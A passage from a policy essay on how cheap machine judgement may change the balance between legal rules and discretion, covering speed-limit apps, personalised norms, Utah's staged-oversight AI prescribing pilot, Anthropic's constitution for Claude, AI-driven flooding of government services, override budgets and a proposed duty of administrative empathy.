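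In Kaplow's terms, this is a forecast that very detailed rules will become cheap to write. A microdirective is a kind of rule, because the machine sets its content before the driver acts, and it leaves nobody with discretion.

The machine needs a precisely stated objective. If its only objective were to prevent accidents, it would direct every driver to stay parked. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable to save a minute's travel, and how much fuel and pollution should count. Legislators who disagree about these questions can still agree on a limit of 55 miles per hour, but they would have to resolve their disagreement before they could give the machine an objective. The US Sentencing Commission wanted equal treatment but never decided how much a defendant's care for a sick parent should count, and a computer would not have resolved that question.

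For the late claimant, lawmakers would have to put a value on prompt claims, on the cost of checking old evidence and on the hardship of losing the money. This could be useful, because a government that placed no value on hardship would have to write that down, and people could argue about the objective if it were published. But a personal command sent in advance would help her less than it would help a driver, since no message could have got her out of hospital sooner. She needs a person or a machine to consider, after the deadline, why she was late.

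In *Law's Algorithm*, the law professor John McGinnis and Steve Wasick expect computers to strengthen the case for standards instead. McGinnis's summary of the article, *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* in Law & Liberty, uses the example of Montana, which in the 1990s replaced a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Many drivers went to court, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave them too little notice of what they had to do. McGinnis suggests that an app could search past decisions and predict what speed a court would consider reasonable on a given road at a given time of day. A standard would then be nearly as predictable as a rule, and courts could still adapt it to new situations.

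In both forecasts, a driver sees a number on a screen. The number comes from a legislature's stated objective in one and from past court decisions in the other. Using past decisions avoids having to agree on an objective, but it reproduces whatever was wrong with those decisions and offers little guidance on cases unlike earlier ones. If people follow the app and stop going to court, judges will have fewer opportunities to correct it.

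Kaplow had already pointed out that a standard works like a rule if everyone knows how courts will apply it, for instance because they always rely on the same government study. The same would happen if everyone could ask the software that would decide their case. That would be good for drivers, whose speed the police can measure. It would be riskier for a benefits office, because an app that tells claimants which reasons excuse a late claim would also show dishonest ones what to invent. McGinnis and Wasick's approach makes standards more attractive on Kaplow's model but may make Prendergast's problem worse.

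### Would this still be law?

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, object to replacing general norms with personal ones even if the technology works. They accept that general rules are somewhat arbitrary. Because alcohol affects people differently, a single blood alcohol limit for drivers is too strict for some and too lenient for others. An offence of driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit the purpose better, but would leave drivers dependent on the opinion of the police officer who stopped them. Software that assessed each driver's performance directly might avoid both faults. Endicott and Yeung don't object to that in principle, or necessarily to software that decides who passes a driving test.

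Endicott and Yeung do object to software that decides who is competent to vote. A general voting age is a crude measure of competence, but adults should have the vote because they belong to the community, not because they have passed an assessment. Some scholars have also proposed using people's online behaviour to infer who should inherit if they die without a will. Endicott and Yeung reply that the law of wills exists to give people the power to decide, as well as to satisfy their preferences, and that correctly predicting what somebody would have chosen doesn't mean that person chose it.

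Endicott and Yeung derive two principles from such cases. The state must treat people as able to decide and act for themselves, and it must act for reasons that its officials can show and answer for. A norm that comes from patterns in data may fail the second principle, because officials can tell people what the machine requires without being able to say why. They apply the same objection to software that replaces a court's decision with a prediction of what the court would have decided. The objection is stronger against such software than against McGinnis's app, which only advises the driver before a court rules.

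Their argument doesn't rule out every use of machine judgement, and they say they can't list every area where personalised norms are unacceptable. It is also aimed at systems that find patterns in data, whereas a language model can write reasons in ordinary language, though these may not be what produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment suggested that human judges have the same fault, since none of them mentioned sympathy. The principle therefore requires an official who takes responsibility for the reasons and can change the decision if they are bad.

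A benefits office could probably meet both principles by keeping a general deadline and a general hardship clause, letting software apply them, and making an official answerable for the results. It would have more trouble if it replaced the general deadline with one calculated for each claimant. The woman in hospital might well get more time, and her phone could tell her the exact day. But if she thought the deadline was still too short, she would have no general norm to cite against the office, and the official might have only the calculation to show her.

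## Do institutions loosen their rules when machines can judge?

A benefits office that let software apply a general hardship clause would be loosening its rules because judging individual cases had become easier. Clear examples of this from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Utah has let an AI prescribe drugs under supervision that relaxes in stages, but only from a short list. Anthropic wants its model to use judgement, but lets operators restrict the model. AI has also made it easier to send requests to governments, and the quickest way for governments to cope is to make applying harder.

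### Would officials have more time for people?

The law professor Cary Coglianese made the optimistic case in *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He expects software to take over many decisions that officials now make, such as who qualifies for disability benefits, and thinks it could make them fairer and faster. Officials would have fewer files to process and could spend more time with the people affected. He acknowledges that offices full of human officials can also be "cold and sterile". He has pointed to a Social Security office where some judges approved fewer than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%, and an applicant assigned to one of the strictest judges there might well prefer a consistent machine.

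Coglianese therefore opposes a right to a human decision, because it would preserve human errors as well as human kindness. He suggests a right to human empathy instead. Courts could require agencies to provide someone to listen and help when a person has enough at stake. This might make people more willing to accept a decision, but the woman who claimed late because she was in hospital would get her money only if the listener could reopen the case or help her do so.

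It also depends on what governments do with the time they save. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staffing and resource cuts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes him as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI agents in general, not decisions on food assistance. At the same event, an adviser at the US border agency argued for keeping humans involved, so Rojas's view was not a settled government position.

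Even so, Rojas described the reverse of what Coglianese hopes for. The department had already lost staff and wanted AI to do work it could no longer pay people to do or check. He also wanted the agents to have "minimal privileges", which is sensible if nobody is watching them closely. Staff cuts could therefore reduce discretion in two ways, by removing the officials who had it and by giving managers a reason not to pass it on to the software.

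In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) expect discretion to move between levels of government rather than disappear. AI would settle routine matters, and officials would concentrate on difficult ones. In the Spanish region of Valencia, for example, software called SALER checks public contracts for financial irregularities, and civil servants decide how to respond to its alerts. Goldsmith and Yang chose their examples to illustrate staff keeping their discretion, so the examples can't show how often this happens.

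### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has loosened its rules for medical AI by using its own discretion in favour of particular companies. Its Office of AI Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the regulator for that field agrees, to find out whether the rule should change. For a pilot on repeat prescriptions, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing and on who may do what in medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a later pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses mild acne and issues the first prescription without a doctor's appointment.

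It gave the AI much less freedom. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and never pills. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The office writes exclusions into each agreement so that they are not "left to anyone's judgment in the moment". It will expect similar "deterministic, rules-based guardrails" from any company that proposes an AI for new prescriptions.

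The physicians' review is the part that relaxes. The patient numbers below come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
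| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. A severe adverse event would bring back full review.

Agreement with physicians is a reasonable test for a system that chooses from a short list, but a poor test of context-sensitivity, because an AI would score lower for noticing something both physicians had overlooked. The last stage can also miss mistakes. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were unsuitable, a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average, and none about 35% of the time. Reports of side effects would reveal some of those the sample missed, but probably not a cream that didn't work.

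Patients with unusual cases need to be referred to a human, so it matters whether the company has a reason to avoid referrals. Utah says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients, and patients can consult a physician for free at any time. Managers at naviHealth, by contrast, allegedly disciplined staff whose patients stayed longer than the software predicted. Nolla hopes its app will leave dermatologists more time for complex cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Coglianese hopes for the same in government offices.

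Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the state supervises its prescribing pilots. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own laws, and asked whether the prescribing system is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah has also tightened the terms of an earlier pilot. The company Doctronic could once move to lighter review after its AI had handled 250 repeat prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 for each group of drugs.

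### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 instead generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic accepts that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Operators have removed human discretion for much the same reasons. Anthropic still favours judgement because rules can't cover every situation and can do harm where following them no longer serves their purpose.

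Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from obeying a bad rule. It gives the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A benefits official who refuses an obviously deserving claim to avoid blame may learn something similar. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because it thinks a mistake there would do more harm than rigidity does.

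However, there is usually an operator between Claude and the customer. Operators can narrow what Claude does, and Anthropic wants Claude to follow such instructions even without an explanation, as a new employee would follow a manager's, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But operators may not turn Claude against the customer. For instance, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, regardless of the operator's instructions, so that they can look elsewhere.

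If an airline's policy clearly rules out exceptions for bereavement, Claude should tell a bereaved passenger that it can't change her ticket. Anthropic's preference for judgement affects her only if the airline gives Claude some discretion, and an airline that chooses its agent by testing how well it follows policy probably doesn't want to give it any.

### Agentic flooding

A government that wanted to consider individual circumstances would have to read what people send it, and AI has made persuasive letters easy to produce. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search.

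A search for examples in 12 countries found 84 potential cases in 11 of them. It included a case only if an official or another reputable source attributed the surge to AI, and officials did so in 58 of the 84. In 87% of the cases, the AI produced text and a person did the rest. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to claim disability benefits with medical certificates written by AI.

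Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused these surges, or to know how common they are. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022, but their method would also miss any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI. They judge the damage so far to be moderate.

Governments responded explicitly in just over half of the cases. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service's design in 13. Friction means anything that makes a request harder to submit, such as a fee, a limit on the number of requests or an in-person appointment. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some comments on an energy plan based on the sender's internet address.

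AI tools have been a more common response than friction, but nearly all handle only one step, such as sorting public comments. Friction is the fastest response because it needs little new technology, whereas redesigning a service properly can take years. Schmitz and colleagues think governments may therefore turn to friction by default when a surge arrives. It mostly deters people who are poor or bad with computers, much as the demands for documents did in American welfare offices. It may deter dishonest people less, because a $50 fee is a serious obstacle to somebody with no income but not to a fraudster who expects $3,000.

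Calling this "flooding" also makes the extra requests sound less legitimate than many are. Some come from people who always had a good claim but couldn't manage the paperwork. Governments have sometimes relied on this difficulty to keep costs down, and Britain's welfare department bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone entitled to benefits to claim them, the government would have to find more money or cut benefits, even if processing the forms cost very little.

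A hardship clause is especially exposed to a surge in claims, because it invites people to explain themselves in their own words. Suppose 1,000 late claimants write to an office each year, and AI raises that to 10,000. If reading each file takes $200 of an official's time, the annual cost rises from $200,000 to $2 million, and the office has a strong reason to abolish the clause. If software can read each file for $6, all 10,000 cost $60,000, less than the office used to spend on 1,000. Software could therefore make it possible to keep the clause, as far as the cost of reading is concerned.

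It wouldn't show the office which letters were true, which is the harder problem in Prendergast's model. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks, which would let an office limit the number of claims per person and fill in facts the government already holds. A hospital's records could confirm the woman's three-week stay, but they probably couldn't show that another claimant had sat beside a dying child.

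### A limited number of overrides

An organisation that fears too many exceptions could allow a fixed number and let officials choose the cases. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use such an allowance. In their model, one resource, such as a place in supported housing, becomes available each period, and two households need it. The default rule gives it to the needier household. The official can override the rule to give it to the household that would benefit more, but only K times in T periods.

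The official should override when the gain is at least the value of saving the override for later. This threshold falls as the end of the period approaches, because an unused override will soon be worthless, and it is lower for an official with more overrides left.

The smallest interesting case has two weeks and one override. The official measures gains in extra months of stable housing, and learns each week's gain only when that week's households arrive. The table gives two possible patterns, with invented numbers.

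| | Rare, large gains | Similar gains |
|---|---|---|
| The default is already best | 50% of weeks | 50% of weeks |
| Overriding gains a little | 30% of weeks: 2 months | 25% of weeks: 4.8 months |
| Overriding gains more | 20% of weeks: 10 months | 25% of weeks: 5.6 months |
| Threshold in week one | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Chance of overriding in week one | 20% | 50% |

The threshold in week one is the average gain the official can expect in week two, counting weeks with no gain as zero. In the first column this is 30% of 2 months plus 20% of 10 months, or 2.6 months. An official who could gain two months in week one should wait, because week two might bring a ten-month case. In the second column the average is the same, but every gain is well above it, so the official should use the override at the first opportunity.

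In Pokharel and colleagues' model, how often officials override depends on how the gains are spread out, not on their total size. If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and the official would make the same choices. They prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides and for a broad class of distributions. A manager who sees few overrides therefore can't conclude that overrides do little good.

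Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers had no formal scoring system and no official provision for overrides, so the researchers used a simple decision tree to reconstruct the usual practice and treated departures from it as overrides.

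Caseworkers sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the usual practice would have given it transitional housing. They were less likely to do this when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. About four more departures (one standard deviation) went with 19% lower odds. There is weak evidence that upgrades from shelter to transitional housing also became more likely. The odds of an override of either kind were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, which would make sense if caseworkers had a weekly allowance of overrides and used it early. But households with unusual needs may also have waited over the weekend for a decision. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the effect of vacancies could mean only that caseworkers respond to scarcity. The data fit the model but are only a weak test of it.

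An allowance would still suit some offices. It limits the harm from exceptions without anyone having to list the acceptable reasons in advance, and it stops an official from giving in to everyone who asks. But it treats identical cases differently. In the first column of the table, a household that could gain two months loses out if it applies in week one but gets the place if it applies in week two and the official still has the override. Each exception in this model also takes a place from a needier household.

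Software that could easily estimate gains would help with the timing. If decisions could wait until the end of the month, it could compare all the cases and pick the ones with the most to gain, whichever week they arrived. A limit would still be needed, because in the model it comes from the number of places and the patience of managers, and neither grows when judgement gets easier.

### A legal duty of empathy

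In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2022) proposes a legal duty of "administrative empathy" that would require public authorities to find out what different citizens need and keep their dealings with them meaningful. Officials used to forgive an occasional first mistake, and she argues that automated systems have removed this protection from the people most likely to need it, such as those who are old, ill, very poor or unable to read well.

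Before making decisions, an authority would have a duty to consider whether to automate a service at all, and to design forms and websites that people with different abilities can use. Afterwards, it would have to gather relevant information that the automated system had missed and, in limited circumstances, could forgive mistakes made in good faith. Courts and tribunals would have a similar but narrower duty on appeal. For the woman in hospital, the first stage might mean a question on the claim form about whether anything had prevented her from applying sooner, and the second might require somebody to read the hospital's letter before refusing her.

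The usual objection to exceptions is that they undermine equal treatment. Ranchordás quotes the legal scholar Brenner Fissell, who argues that once emotion enters a decision, the decision-maker's "heart" becomes a new source of law. This lets in considerations that no legislature approved, often those of an elite, and may produce inconsistent results. Marvin Frankel made nearly the same complaint about sentencing.

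Ranchordás tries to avoid the objection by limiting the proposal. She doesn't want regular exceptions or individualised justice, and she argues that empathy can promote equal treatment. A website that only confident readers can use does not treat everyone alike, even if its rules are the same for all. This answers the objection well for the first part of the duty, since a clearer form favours nobody. A clearer form also leaves the authority with most of the control it wants, though it may bring in more claims.

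The second part is harder to defend in this way, because forgiving one person's mistake is an exception unless the authority forgives everyone who made the same mistake for a similar reason. If the authority published a list of mistakes it forgives, it would only have a more generous rule. Without a list, it would have to make sure that different officials forgave the same things. Software could help by searching earlier decisions for similar cases before an official refused. If the authority had excused a claimant who was in hospital in March, it would then have to excuse one who was in hospital in June or explain the difference.

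That would answer the complaint about inconsistency, but not the one about authority. If the legislature set a 30-day deadline with no exceptions, an office that excused everyone who missed it because of a hospital stay would still be disobeying the law. A statutory hardship clause would solve this, because the legislature would then have approved the exceptions in general terms. The Dutch cabinet refused to give its benefits office this kind of clause.
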